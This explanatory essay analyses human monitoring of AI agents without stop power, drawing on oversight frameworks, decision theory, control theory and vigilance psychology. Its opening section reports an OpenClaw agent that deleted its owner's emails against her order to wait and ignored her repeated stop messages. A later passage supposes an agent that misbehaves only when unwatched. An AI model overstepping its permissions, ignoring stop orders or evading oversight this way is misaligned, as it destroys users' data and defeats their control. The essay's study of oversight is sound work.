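# The value and the limits of monitoring an AI system without the power to stop it

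## What it means to watch a system one cannot stop

Monitoring means observing a system as it operates, whether the observer is a person or software. Pilots monitor autopilots, factory operators monitor robots, and a growing number of people monitor AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or an email account. Monitoring is different from control, though the two are easy to confuse because the same person often does both. Many observers cannot stop the system they watch, and others can stop it only after the damage is done. Their monitoring may still be useful, and how useful depends on what they can do with what they see and how quickly they can do it.

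### An inbox in February 2026

Summer Yue directs research at Meta's superintelligence lab on alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. In February 2026 she was trying out OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through ordinary chat apps. According to the security news site Krebs on Security (2026), OpenClaw was released in November 2025 and is most useful when it has complete access to its user's digital life. Yue ran hers on a Mac mini and messaged it from her phone over WhatsApp.

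Meta's head of AI safety had let an AI system sort a small "toy" inbox for weeks, and she said its success there had won her trust (Landymore, *Meta's Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*). She then gave it her real inbox and asked it to suggest what it would archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to".

The agent started deleting anyway. Willison (2026), a programmer, describes Yue's screenshots on his weblog and gives the times. Yue could read the agent's commands in the chat. One carried the comment "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", with an exception for mail on a keep list. At 6:00 PM she asked what was going on. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02, and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, so she gave up on the phone and ran to the Mac mini. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's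 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes a message she later sent the agent, saying she could not get it to stop until she "killed all the processes on the host".

Accounts of the damage differ. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, quotes a speaker at a trade fair who said the entire inbox was gone. IBTimes UK reports that thousands of messages vanished, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete. According to Landymore, the agent itself later wrote that it had trashed or archived "hundreds of emails". That is probably the best figure available, though it comes from a language model's summary of its own work and not from a log.

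Yue blamed compaction. A language model can take in only so much text at once, so when a long session fills that space, the software replaces the older text with a summary. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* likens the loss of detail to the blurring of a compressed photograph. Yue had told the agent in the chat to wait for her approval, but her large inbox filled the space and the summary left out that order. She was not certain that compaction was the only cause. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her saying that she had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files but might have missed one.

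### Why the stop messages did nothing

Compaction may explain why the agent started deleting, but not why three orders to stop had no effect. The best evidence on this is OpenClaw's public source code. *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a code change from the days after the incident, shows how the program had handled such messages until then. It removed spaces from the ends of an incoming message, converted it to lower case, and halted the run if the whole message was "/stop" or one of six single words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit, interrupt. None of Yue's messages match, including "STOP OPENCLAW", which has one extra word.

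A message that fails the check goes to the model as ordinary text, and ordinary text waits its turn. Under the default setting that OpenClaw's documentation described in July 2026, the program holds a new message until the agent's current batch of tool calls has finished, and only then passes it to the model. In some conditions it holds the message until the whole run ends. Even then the model has to read the words as an order and obey them. (The documentation is five months younger than the incident, so the details may have differed in February.)

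A bare "stop" would probably have worked, and several readers told Yue so, according to Tom's Hardware, but her version and settings are not public. The code change added "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything" to the list, but included a test confirming that "do not do that" would still not count. OpenClaw then added that phrase too, according to the release notes for a version numbered 24 February (OpenClaw, 2026). By late 2026, OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* listed twenty English phrases, but no longer included "wait", which would have halted a run in February. The same page gives a separate command for killing background processes that the agent has started, which the user has to ask the agent to run.

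### Seeing, permission and a control that works

Yue had a better view than most watchers get, because she could see the agent's commands, along with comments in plain English. She also had every permission, since she owned the computer, the email account and the agent. But from her phone, she could not find a control that worked fast enough.

Actuation authority is both the permission and the working means to change or stop what a system is doing. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a May 2026 framework for human oversight, draws a similar distinction. It groups the overseer's permissions with skill, willingness and a correct understanding of the situation, and considers separately whether an intervention is available and whether it deals with the risk at hand. A company can grant permission through a job title, but someone still has to build the means to intervene.

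*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) holds that an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) explains the first two. Causal power is the ability to influence the system in ways that bear on one's goals. Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including the system's state, the interventions open to the overseer and their consequences.

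That last definition makes Yue's case harder to classify than it looks. If a bare "stop" would have halted the agent, then she had the causal power to stop it but didn't know how. The distinction made no difference to her email, but it matters to a designer, because a user who lacks knowledge needs a control that is impossible to overlook, while a user who lacks power needs a new control. OpenClaw's developers treated the problem as a lack of knowledge and widened the list of stop phrases. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) remarks more generally that a control that exists in the harness (the software around the model) can still fail at the interface.

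Taking away a watcher's power to act may also change how she sees her own knowledge and her part in what happens. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports on people who oversaw a drone that crashed. Those who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These findings describe feelings, not test scores, so they don't show that powerless watchers see less.

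Some commenters suggested that Yue add a second OpenClaw to watch the first. This would have helped only if she had also given the second one a way to kill the first one's processes, because she could already see what the first was doing.

### Where monitoring sits in supervisory control

Yue was doing what engineers call supervisory control, in which a machine runs the task moment to moment and a person sets goals, watches and steps in. Thomas Sheridan developed the idea for systems such as autopilots and industrial robots. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) applies it to AI agents that write software, and sets out Sheridan's five stages. The supervisor plans, which includes learning what the system can do, then teaches by turning the plan into instructions, monitors, intervenes when she has to, and learns from the result. A short loop runs from intervening back to teaching, so that she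 can correct the instructions during the task. A longer loop runs from intervening through learning to planning, and improves the next task.

Yue's messages failed to stop the agent, but what she saw still led to changes afterward. She described the incident publicly, the agent wrote a rule about prior approval into its memory file, and OpenClaw's developers changed the code. A watcher who cannot intervene at all is in much the same position. Her observations can't help the current run, but they can inform the next one if somebody uses them.

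Supervising a system also places demands on people that operating it does not. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes the shift from operator to supervisor and calls monitoring the hardest function to perform well over time, because attention drifts and anomalies become familiar.

### Four arrangements

Watchers differ in what they can do about what they see. Four arrangements cover most cases, and a car can illustrate all of them.

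| Arrangement | In a car | With an AI agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Record-only monitoring | A dashcam whose footage somebody views after the crash | A saved transcript that somebody reads the next day |
| Advisory monitoring | A passenger who can shout "brake!" | A colleague who follows the agent's activity and can phone its owner |
| A stop that is slow or unreliable | A passenger who can reach the handbrake | Typed messages from a phone |
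| A stop that works in time | A driving instructor with a second brake pedal | A stop button for an agent that is still drafting and has sent nothing |

Record-only monitoring produces a record for later use but cannot affect the system while it runs. In advisory monitoring, the watcher can warn or recommend, but another party decides what to do, so the value of the monitoring depends on whether that party listens and can still act.

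Whether a device belongs in the third or the fourth row depends on the situation. An instructor's pedal works in time on a quiet street at low speed, but it is too slow when a child steps out two metres ahead. Yue had full permission to stop the system, but at her phone she was still in the third row, with a stop that existed and failed each time she tried to use it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* makes the general point that a human "in the loop" is not a meaningful control if that person arrives after the change that matters.

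### Response time and time to harm

A watcher can prevent irreversible damage if her response time is shorter than the time to harm. If it is longer, she can at best limit the damage. Response time runs from the first visible sign of trouble to the moment an intervention takes effect, and it includes noticing the sign, understanding it, deciding, finding the control, and waiting for the control to work. Time to harm runs from the same first sign to damage that cannot be undone.

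Yue's response time was more than three minutes. She had spotted the trouble and was asking questions by 6:00, and she was still typing at 6:03. She then ran to the computer, but nobody has published how long that took. She spent most of the measurable time on a control that didn't work.

If harm means permanently losing mail, Yue's time to harm was longer than the story suggests. The agent's commands moved Gmail messages to the trash, and Clean Email's *How To Recover Deleted Emails* says users have thirty days to restore them from there. Archived mail is not deleted at all. Yue therefore probably reached her Mac mini with weeks to spare, because of the trash folder and not her stop messages. But she had forbidden any action without her approval, and by that standard she was too late from the agent's first command.

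Other agents leave less time to stop them. ClawBeat's *'I broke something'* (2026), a summary of a news report from September 2026, describes a coding agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, or roughly 480 a second. A supervisor with Yue's response time would have seen every file deleted before the agent stopped. If the supervisor had stopped it within ten seconds, nearly 5,000 files would still have been lost, but about 43,000 would have been saved. Because this sort of harm builds up file by file, a late stop can be worth much less than a prompt one and still be worth having. Decision theory has a formula for how the value of a stop falls with delay.

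### What each kind of evidence can contribute

Much of the best evidence on monitoring comes from aviation, medicine and policing, and it applies only partly to AI agents. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* points out that Sheridan built his framework for physical systems with clear ground truth. A pilot can check the altimeter to see whether the autopilot is holding altitude, but someone who sees an AI agent issue a command to trash old mail can't tell from the command whether the owner asked for it.

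Calculating what a warning is worth requires estimates of the odds, the losses and the delay, which laboratory experiments can provide but theory cannot. An experimenter can give one group a working control, deny it to another and measure what each group notices, but the participants are usually volunteers doing simplified tasks with little at stake. Drone crews watch for long hours with lives at stake, and only some of their members can act. Those members also differ from the others in training and duties, so it is hard to say how much of any difference between them comes from the power to act.

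Field trials are the most direct test of monitoring, because they can show whether outcomes improved when somebody was watching, with or without the power to step in. Their subjects are mostly patients and police officers. A police officer who knows about a camera may behave differently because of it, but that doesn't show whether an AI agent would.

Incident investigations provide a timed record of real events, which experiments rarely do, and a reader can use it to work out both response time and time to harm. But they are a skewed sample, because people rarely investigate cases where the watcher stopped the system in time. Yue's case has the same weakness, and nearly everything known about it comes from her own posts. Studies of AI agents under oversight examine the right kind of system. They are the newest evidence, but they will also go out of date soonest, because a result for one model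 may not hold for its successor.

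## What theory says a warning is worth when action comes late

In decision theory, a warning's value is how much it improves the choices people make after receiving it. This is usually called the value of information. *Agent Incentives* (2021), a paper on what an AI agent has reason to observe or influence, credits Ronald Howard with first defining it in 1966.

### Information that changes no decision

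Suppose someone has to choose an action and is unsure about some fact X. The value of information about X is the utility she can expect if she learns X before choosing, minus the utility she can expect if she chooses without it:

VoI(X) = E[ max over a of E(U | a, X) ] − max over a of E(U | a)

Here U is utility, a is any action open to her, and E is an average weighted by probability. In the left-hand term, the maximum is inside the outer average because someone who knows X can pick the best action for each value of X. If the same action is best whatever X is, the two terms are equal and the information is worth nothing.

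*The Value of Information and Control*, a section of a textbook on AI, gives the example of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella. Knowing exactly what the weather will be, instead of relying on a forecast, raises her expected utility from 77 to 91, so the knowledge is worth 14. The knowledge would be worth nothing if she owned no umbrella and had to go out anyway.

Unlike the walker without an umbrella, a person watching a system she can't stop may have other decisions that her information could change. In another of the textbook's examples, someone hears of a possible fire and must decide whether to check for smoke and whether to call for help. The alarm may be unreliable because someone has tampered with it. If she knows nothing about the tampering, her expected utility is −22.6. It rises to −20.9 if she can see whether the alarm has been tampered with, and to −20.7 if she can also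 control the tampering, for example by hiring guards. Seeing the tampering therefore gives her about 90 percent of the gain she would get from also controlling it, because she can still decide whether to call. The numbers are invented, so the 90 percent isn't a general rule, but the example shows that a watcher who can't control one thing may do well if she controls something else that matters.

The same example also shows that control without observation can be harmful. If she decides whether there is smoke but doesn't know whether there is a fire, her expected utility falls to −23.2, below where she started, because smoke that she made or suppressed herself is no evidence about fire.

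In this theory, information never has negative value for a person who makes her own decisions, since she can always ignore it. This guarantee doesn't hold when somebody else decides. *The Value of Environmental Information without Control of Subsequent Decisions* (von Winterfeldt, Kavet and colleagues, 2012) considers a research group that pays for a study while a regulator sets the policy. It shows that the study's value to the group can be negative, but is positive if the research has low enough rates of both false positives and false negatives. Advisory monitoring has the same structure, because the monitor can only warn and the agent's owner decides. If a colleague's mistaken warning leads the owner to stop a healthy run, the monitoring has made things worse.

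### Observability and controllability

Control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and other changing systems, has its own version of the distinction between seeing and acting. Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, writes a linear system as two equations:

dx/dt = Fx + Gu

y = Hx

The state x is a list of numbers that contains everything about the system's past that matters for its future. The inputs u are what someone can do to the system, and the outputs y are what someone can measure. The matrix F determines how the state changes by itself, G determines how the inputs affect it, and H determines how it shows up in the measurements.

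Gilbert (1963) quotes Kalman's earlier definition, under which a system is controllable if some control action can take it from any starting state to any desired state in a finite time. It is observable if no part of its state is hidden from the outputs. Kalman proved that every linear system divides into four parts, according to whether each part is controllable, observable, both or neither. His example is a small circuit with a coil and a capacitor, with voltage as the input and current as the output. One combination of the coil's magnetic flux and the capacitor's charge responds to the voltage but does not affect the current. Another combination affects the current, but the voltage cannot change it.

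People can observe that last part of the circuit but can't control it. Kalman's main theorem implies that an experimenter who starts with the system at rest, applies inputs and records the outputs can identify only the part that is both controllable and observable. She will learn about the part she cannot influence only if it happens to be active while she is measuring. Kalman's results are for linear systems, so the theorem doesn't apply to an AI agent, which isn't linear. But it still suggests a reasonable argument for watching systems in real operation as well as testing them, because tests reveal only the behavior that testers know how to provoke.

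Both properties require only that the time taken be finite, whether that is a second or a century, so a fully observable and controllable system can still go out of control before its operator can correct it. Control engineers have sometimes overlooked this. In his introduction to the published version of a 1989 lecture by Stein (2003), Karl Åström recalls young researchers who had heard it and said they had believed that only controllability and observability mattered. Stein's lecture was about dangerous systems, most of which diverge too fast for anyone to control by hand. One of his examples was the Saab Gripen, a fighter aircraft that crashed while landing on an early test flight in 1989.

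### What delay does to correction

If a controller is perfect except that every correction arrives late by a fixed delay, the remaining disturbance is its current value minus its value one delay ago. The correction cancels nearly all of a slowly drifting disturbance, because those two values are almost the same. If the disturbance swings back and forth quickly, the correction arrives out of step and may push in the wrong direction.

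*Limitations for SISO systems*, a set of lecture notes on loops with a single input and a single output, turns this into a limit. For a disturbance of frequency ω and a delay θ, the fraction that remains after correction is roughly ωθ. This reaches 1 when ω is about 1/θ, so correction stops helping when swings complete a cycle in less than about six times the delay. A supervisor who takes three minutes to respond (Yue took at least that long) can't smooth out swings that complete a cycle in under about 18 minutes. With a delay of half an hour, the limit is about three hours.

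Delay is worse still when errors grow by themselves. The standard example is balancing a stick on the palm of the hand, where a small tilt becomes a larger one unless the hand moves. Stein could balance a long stick in front of a room full of people but found a very short one impossible, because short sticks fall faster. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, prove a lower limit on how much the system must amplify errors in what the person sees, in the worst case:

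worst-case amplification ≥ exp(delay × growth rate of the tilt)

The limit holds whatever strategy the person's brain uses. Leong and Doyle's figures for an arm, a light stick with an effective length of one metre, and a typical visual delay of 0.3 seconds give a limit of about 2.6 for someone who looks near the top of the stick. With a delay of half a second, the limit is about 4.9. Practice helps people balance sticks, but Leong and Doyle attribute this to trained people having shorter delays, which lower the limit.

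They also describe a quick demonstration. If you hold your head still and shake your hand in front of your eyes, the hand blurs. If you hold your hand still and shake your head at the same speed, the hand looks much sharper. The same eye muscles are used both times, but in the first case they depend on vision, which is slow, and in the second on a reflex from the inner ear, which has very little delay. Better muscles wouldn't reduce the blur. Similarly, a faster stop button is of little use to a supervisor who takes ten minutes to realise that something is wrong.

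How closely the stick resembles an AI agent depends on the kind of failure. If an agent puts an email in the wrong folder, the error doesn't grow over time. But an early mistake can compound when an agent builds each step on the last one, and then the growth rate matters as much as the delay.

### Remote manipulators and the origin of supervisory control

Supervisory control began with this problem of delay. In the early 1960s, engineers expected to need remote manipulators (mechanical arms that a person operates from a distance) on the Moon. A radio signal takes about 2.6 seconds to get there and back, so an operator on Earth would have to wait that long to see the result of each movement.

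Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, timed people doing a simple task through a delay. They found that under some conditions they could predict how long the task would take from measurements made without any delay. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, studied more complex tasks and explained why such predictions work. Most operators, without instruction, adopted what he called a "move-and-wait" strategy. They made a movement without feedback, stopped until they could see its result, and made the next one. The extra time depended on the number of waits.

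A task with twenty waits would take about 52 seconds longer on the Moon. On Mars, where a signal's round trip takes roughly 6 to 44 minutes, the same task would take 2 to 15 hours longer. The work is slow, but the operator still has full control because nothing happens while she waits.

Move-and-wait therefore works only if nothing changes during the wait. Yue tried to set up the same arrangement with her agent, but it didn't wait. On the Moon, waiting itself would be the problem if an object started to slip from the arm's grip or the arm was about to hit something, because the arm would have to react sooner than anyone on Earth could tell it to.

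As a remedy, Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) proposed putting a computer at the remote end that could make limited decisions while a person supervised from a distance. The computer would handle whatever needed a quick reaction, such as keeping hold of an object, and the person would decide what to pick up next and whether the plan still made sense. Niemeyer (2016), in *Telerobotics*, places this at one extreme of a range of designs. At the other, the user controls the robot's motion directly, with no automatic help.

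The people who invented supervisory control assumed that the supervisor would be too late for fast events. Their design could rely on a person watching from Earth because something on the spot was already responding when an object slipped. A company that gives an AI agent a human supervisor but nothing that reacts quickly has adopted only half of that design.

### A model of a late stop

A simple model can show how much value a warning loses when action is delayed. A run of the system fails with probability p, and a failure causes a loss L if nobody intervenes, so the average loss per run is then p × L. A watcher notices the failure with probability d. If she intervenes before the harm occurs, she succeeds with probability e.

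What remains is the chance that it comes in time. T is the response time and τ is the mean time to harm. The simplest assumption is that the harm, if it has not happened yet, is equally likely to happen in any given minute, however long the failure has already lasted. The time to harm then follows what statisticians call an exponential distribution, and the chance that it is longer than T is exp(−T/τ). Multiplying everything together gives:

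Loss avoided per run = p × L × d × e × exp(−T/τ)

In an invented example, an agent fails once in a thousand runs (p = 0.001) and causes a loss of $100,000 when it does. The watcher notices 80 percent of failures, her interventions work 90 percent of the time if they are early enough, and the mean time to harm is ten minutes. Without intervention, the average loss is $100 a run, which is the most that a perfect and instantaneous watcher could save.

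| Response time | Saved per run | Saved if she noticed every failure | Saved if she responded in half the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 minute | $65 | $81 | $68 |
| 5 minutes | $44 | $55 | $56 |
| 10 minutes | $26 | $33 | $44 |
| 30 minutes | $3.60 | $4.50 | $16 |
| 60 minutes | $0.18 | $0.22 | $3.60 |

A watcher who responds within a minute saves about $65 a run, and one who takes half an hour saves about $3.60. If a run lasts an hour and a watcher costs $30 an hour, the savings from stopping runs alone cover the quick watcher's pay but not the slow one's.

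The response time also determines whether better detection or a faster response would save more. At one minute, perfect detection adds $16 a run in savings, while halving the response time adds only about $3. At thirty minutes, perfect detection adds less than a dollar, while halving the response time more than quadruples the savings. The two improvements add the same amount at about four and a half minutes. An organisation whose staff take half an hour to act would therefore gain little from a better alarm, unless it also led them to act sooner.

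Only the ratio of T to τ matters, so doubling the time to harm saves as much as halving the response time. With a thirty-minute response, slowing the harm from ten minutes to twenty raises the savings to the same $16. Gmail's trash folder slowed the harm to Yue by much more.

*Describing and Valuing Interventions That Observe or Control Decision Situations*, a paper on decision analysis, warns that a perfect intervention can be worth a lot even when a somewhat imperfect one is worth little, so an analyst who has calculated only the perfect case may recommend the wrong thing. In this model, a stop button with perfect detection and no delay saves $90 a run, and a manager who relies on that figure may end up paying for one that saves $3.60.

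### What watching can save without a stop

In the model, a watcher who can't intervene has e = 0 and saves nothing. But the model covers only the current run, and her information may change later decisions or decisions other people make.

Repairing the cause is likely to save the most. Over 10,000 runs, the failures in the example cost $1 million on average. If a record of what went wrong leads to a fix that halves the failure rate, having that fix from the first run saves about $500,000. The thirty-minute stop saves about $36,000 over the same runs. To match the fix, a stop would have to work within about 3.6 minutes.

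That comparison flatters the record, because somebody usually has to see a failure before they can fix its cause. If the fix comes straight after the first failure, it arrives after about 1,000 runs on average and saves about $450,000, which is still more than twelve times as much as the slow stop. The number of runs matters a great deal, though. Over only 100 runs there will probably be no failure to learn from, and the record saves about $240 on average against about $360 from the slow stop. Record-only monitoring is therefore worth most for systems that people run many times in much the same form. (The savings from a fix and a stop also overlap. Once the fix has halved the failure rate, the stop saves only half as much per run.)

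A watcher can also warn the people who might be harmed. Nobody can stop a hurricane, but a forecast gives people time to board up their windows or leave. Similarly, customers who learn that an AI agent has published their passwords can change them. The formula still applies if e is the share of the loss that those people can avoid and T is the time until they have acted on the warning.

Sometimes the watcher can reach someone who can stop the system. If a watcher who would have responded in one minute has to phone the owner instead, the call adds five minutes, and the owner acts on half of such calls, the savings fall from $65 a run to about $20. That is still more than five times what the thirty-minute stop saves. A trial in Newark, New Jersey, tested one way to shorten this chain of communication by giving street-camera operators patrol cars they could dispatch.

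Deterrence fits the theory of information less neatly, because it can work even if nobody ever looks at the recording. It depends on the observed party expecting someone to look, so a dummy camera may deter a thief as well as a real one. That party has to know about the monitoring, mind the consequences and be able to behave differently. The people around an AI agent are the obvious ones to deter. An engineer who expects an auditor to read the agent's logs may take more care over its permissions.

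Finally, a record can help establish who was responsible by showing who gave the instruction, who chose the settings and who ignored the alert. It can also clear people of blame. When a court orders one party to compensate another, the payment transfers the loss without reducing it, so a calculation like this one should count a saving only if people become more careful as a result. Victims may still value the compensation for its own sake.

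### When the assumptions fail

The model treats detection and speed as separate, but a watcher often becomes surer by waiting. With a mean time to harm of ten minutes, each extra minute of waiting has to raise her chance of detection by about a tenth (from 80 to 88 percent, say) to make up for the delay. The model also leaves out the burden of false alarms, which can be large when real failures are rare.

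The exponential distribution is used here for convenience. If harm always came exactly ten minutes after the first sign, a nine-minute response would be as good as an instant one and an eleven-minute response would be worthless. Real failures are probably a mixture of quick and slow ones. Suppose half have a mean time to harm of 1 minute and half a mean of 19 minutes, so that the overall mean is still ten. A one-minute response then saves about $47 a run, compared with $65 under a single exponential distribution, and a thirty-minute response saves about $7.40, compared with $3.60. Using only the average can therefore overstate the value of fast stops and understate the value of slow ones. When damage builds up at a steady rate, as with the coding agent's file deletions, the share that a stop can prevent falls linearly with delay until it reaches zero.

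Another weakness of the model is its assumption that the chance of failure is fixed. Developers update AI agents often, and a fix for one version may not help with the next. The model would also fail for an agent that behaved badly only when it judged that nobody was watching, because its failures would cluster where d is lowest.

The calculation in favour of records also assumes that somebody understands the cause well enough to fix it and that somebody will pay for the repair. Otherwise, the record may still justify retiring the system, which avoids the full $100 of expected loss per run and makes sense if a run earns less than that.

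The other condition is that there are later runs to protect. If the first failure is a catastrophe that ends everything, repair comes too late and the half-million-dollar saving drops to zero. The risk grows with the number of runs, and an agent that fails once in a thousand runs on average is almost certain to fail at least once in 10,000. The thirty-minute stop would prevent between 3 and 4 percent of such catastrophes. A record could prevent more only if the same fault had already caused a milder failure, and somebody had read about it and acted before the next run.

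## Laboratory experiments on sustained watching

Since the 1940s, psychologists have found that people watching for something rare usually detect less of it, or respond more slowly, the longer they watch. They call this the vigilance decrement. The model of a late stop leaves it out and gives the watcher the same chance of noticing a failure after two hours as when she first sat down.

### Mackworth's clock

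During the Second World War, British airmen patrolled the Bay of Biscay, watching radar screens for blips from German submarines. They missed more blips as a patrol went on, although they seemed highly motivated, according to *Vigilance* (See, 2014), a review of the research for people who manage sentries. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

Mackworth built a blank clock face with a black pointer that moved 0.3 inches every second. Occasionally it moved 0.6 inches instead, and participants had to press a key when they saw this double jump. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, gives 12 double jumps in 20 minutes, or one movement in 100, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 per half-hour, or about one in 150.

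The longest watches lasted two hours. Detection fell by about 10 percent after the first half-hour and then declined more gradually for the rest of the watch, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter on how the research applies to tank crews. Later experiments produced a similar curve. Warren Teichner concluded in a 1974 review, cited by See, that the decline is typically complete within 20 to 35 minutes and that at least half of it happens in the first 15.

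Mackworth also tried to prevent the decline. Shalev reports that people who took a half-hour break after their first half-hour recovered fully. A second group waited for a telephone message while they watched. Their detection rose sharply when the message came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder, but having to wait for it had made them worse overall. A third group had a second display showing an aircraft that entered a supposed danger zone after an hour. Mackworth told them to be on high alert at that point and to expect more signals, but this made no difference. An interruption seems to have helped more than knowing that the next few minutes were important.

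Mackworth's participants had no power over what they watched. Pressing the key recorded that they had seen the pointer make a double jump, but it didn't stop the pointer. According to See, one defining feature of a vigilance task is that nothing the observer does affects whether or when a signal appears. Mackworth had no comparison group whose keypress stopped anything, so we can't tell from his experiments whether powerlessness contributed to the decline.

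### Failing to see and failing to report

A person reading an AI agent's commands might not notice that one of them deletes files, or she might notice it and assume the owner asked for it. Either way she raises no alarm, so an experimenter who counts only alarms can't tell the two failures apart.

Signal detection theory distinguishes an observer's sensitivity from her criterion for reporting a signal. In this theory, every event gives the observer some evidence that a signal is present. Signals give more evidence than harmless events on average, but the two ranges overlap, so she has to set a threshold, called her criterion, and report whatever exceeds it. Her sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. Raising the criterion reduces both correct detections (hits) and false alarms.

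Suppose an observer starts her watch with 84 percent hits and 6.7 percent false alarms, a d′ of 2.5. An hour later, her hits have fallen to 69 percent. If her false alarms have fallen to 2.3 percent, d′ is still 2.5 and she has only become more reluctant to report. If her false alarms are still at 6.7 percent, d′ has dropped to 2.0 and she has become worse at telling signals from noise.

Psychologists began applying the theory to vigilance in the early 1960s and disagreed at once. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a history of the field, describes two papers from 1963. In one, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that their observers' criterion had become stricter. In the other, Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found a loss of sensitivity. By the late 1970s most researchers thought changes in the criterion explained most of the decline. Raja Parasuraman argued that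 sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and the observer had to compare each one with a standard held in memory.

In 1995, See and colleagues published a meta-analysis and concluded that observers lose sensitivity in many more kinds of task than researchers had thought. It covered 42 studies from 1980 to 1992, with 138 experimental conditions. For each condition, they subtracted sensitivity in the last period of the watch from sensitivity in the first, and divided the difference by a measure of random variation. Klein and Feltmate reproduce the results. The average effect was 0.71, and nearly every condition showed some loss. The 45 conditions with fast events, a remembered standard and simple sensory signals averaged 0.72. Much of the rest showed a similar loss, including 30 conditions with fast events but no remembered standard, which averaged 0.74.

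The main objection to this concerns false alarms, which are very rare in most vigilance experiments. Suppose an observer's criterion becomes stricter during a test, lowering her false-alarm rate from 0.1 percent to 0.02 percent. With 200 harmless events per period, she will probably make no false alarms in either the first or the last period. The experimenter sees her hits fall while her false alarms stay at zero, and wrongly calculates a loss of sensitivity.

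Thomson and colleagues tested this in 2016, in an experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe. Participants had to respond when a word named a four-legged animal. One group was also given the names of animals without four legs, which were tempting enough to cause false alarms. When the researchers compared responses to the targets with responses to these lures, the criterion still became stricter over time, but the loss of sensitivity disappeared. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, reach the same conclusion for another task. Klein and Feltmate agree that low false-alarm rates can create an apparent loss of sensitivity, but think it unwarranted to reject the loss altogether. The figure of 0.71 is therefore doubtful. The shift in criterion is better supported, since both sides of the dispute report it.

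### Worn out, bored or thinking about something else

Signal detection theory describes the decline without explaining it. According to See, the most broadly supported explanation is resource theory, which holds that a demanding task uses up the limited resources attention depends on faster than the brain restores them.

Some experiments fit well with the idea that sustained watching depletes a mental resource. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people detect fewer signals when the harmless events between them come faster, even if the proportion of signals stays the same. They also do worse when events come at irregular intervals, which deprives them of the short rests they could otherwise take between events. Grier (2003) cites people's high scores on a standard NASA questionnaire about mental workload as evidence against the older view that observers' performance declines because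 they have too little to do. But high scores are weak evidence of a depleted resource, because forcing oneself to attend to something dull is also hard work.

The older view also had experimental support. Adams (1963), in *Experimental Studies of Human Vigilance*, describes a three-hour test on a simulated air-defence display with six aircraft symbols. Twelve people had only to report when a letter beside an aircraft changed from G to F. Another twelve also had to decide whether the aircraft was above or below the centre line and whether its number was odd or even. Adams concluded that these extra decisions held back the decline in performance, whereas they should have worsened it if the decline came simply from using up a resource. But responses were not significantly faster when signals came once a minute than when they came once every five minutes, which is evidence against the idea that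 stimulation of any kind keeps people alert. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites experiments in which raising the mental demand beyond a rather low level brought the decline back.

Mind-wandering predicts a different pattern of misses. Someone whose eyes have become less sensitive will mostly miss faint signals, but someone who is thinking about dinner will miss obvious ones too. Klein and Feltmate describe a study that used this difference by plotting detection against signal strength early and late in the watch. The researchers found evidence of lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more lapses, all at once. When others applied the same method to a large existing set of data, the lapses remained but the evidence of lower sensitivity did not. (A lapse in the data could also be a deliberate rest, so this doesn't establish what people were doing instead.)

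Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single explanation will cover everything, and the experiments seem to support this. The main cause matters to someone designing a monitoring job, because shorter watches would help with exhaustion, while a bored watcher might do better with some decisions to make.

### Rare targets

People detect a smaller share of signals when signals are rarer, and respond more slowly to the ones they detect. In a 1969 experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, Alan Baddeley and Peter Colquhoun varied the share of trials with a signal from 2 percent to 36 percent. Hits and false alarms both rose as signals became more common, as they would if people report signals more readily when they expect more of them.

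Part of this is rational. Gawron (2019), in *The Watching*, gives the formula for the best criterion:

best β = [P(N) / P(S)] × [(V(CR) + C(FA)) / (V(H) + C(M))]

Here β is how many times more likely the evidence must be under a signal than under a harmless event before the observer reports it. P(N) and P(S) are the probabilities of a harmless event and a signal. The second fraction is the value of a correct rejection plus the cost of a false alarm, divided by the value of a hit plus the cost of a miss. If one action in 10,000 is harmful and the second fraction is 1/1,000, because misses do so much more harm than false alarms, the best β is about 10. If hits and misses mattered no more than correct rejections and false alarms, the best β would be 9,999, and a sensible observer would hardly ever report anything.

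Expectations may also explain some of the decline over time. People often begin a watch expecting too many signals, perhaps because their training contained so many, and become stricter about what counts as a signal as they learn the real rate. Klein and Feltmate report that one researcher who reanalysed 30 published studies found strong support for this. A stricter observer misses more signals, so they seem rarer than they are and she becomes stricter still. Gawron calls this the vicious circle hypothesis. Complacency means checking a system less than its real failure rate warrants, so an observer who has only corrected an overestimate, and is checking about as much as she should, is not complacent.

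Gawron says that newly trained operators' performance declines less if signals were rare in training, while *Vigilance and Target Detection* says that people trained with frequent signals do better afterwards. Both can be true if training with frequent signals raises the overall level of detection but leaves more room for it to decline.

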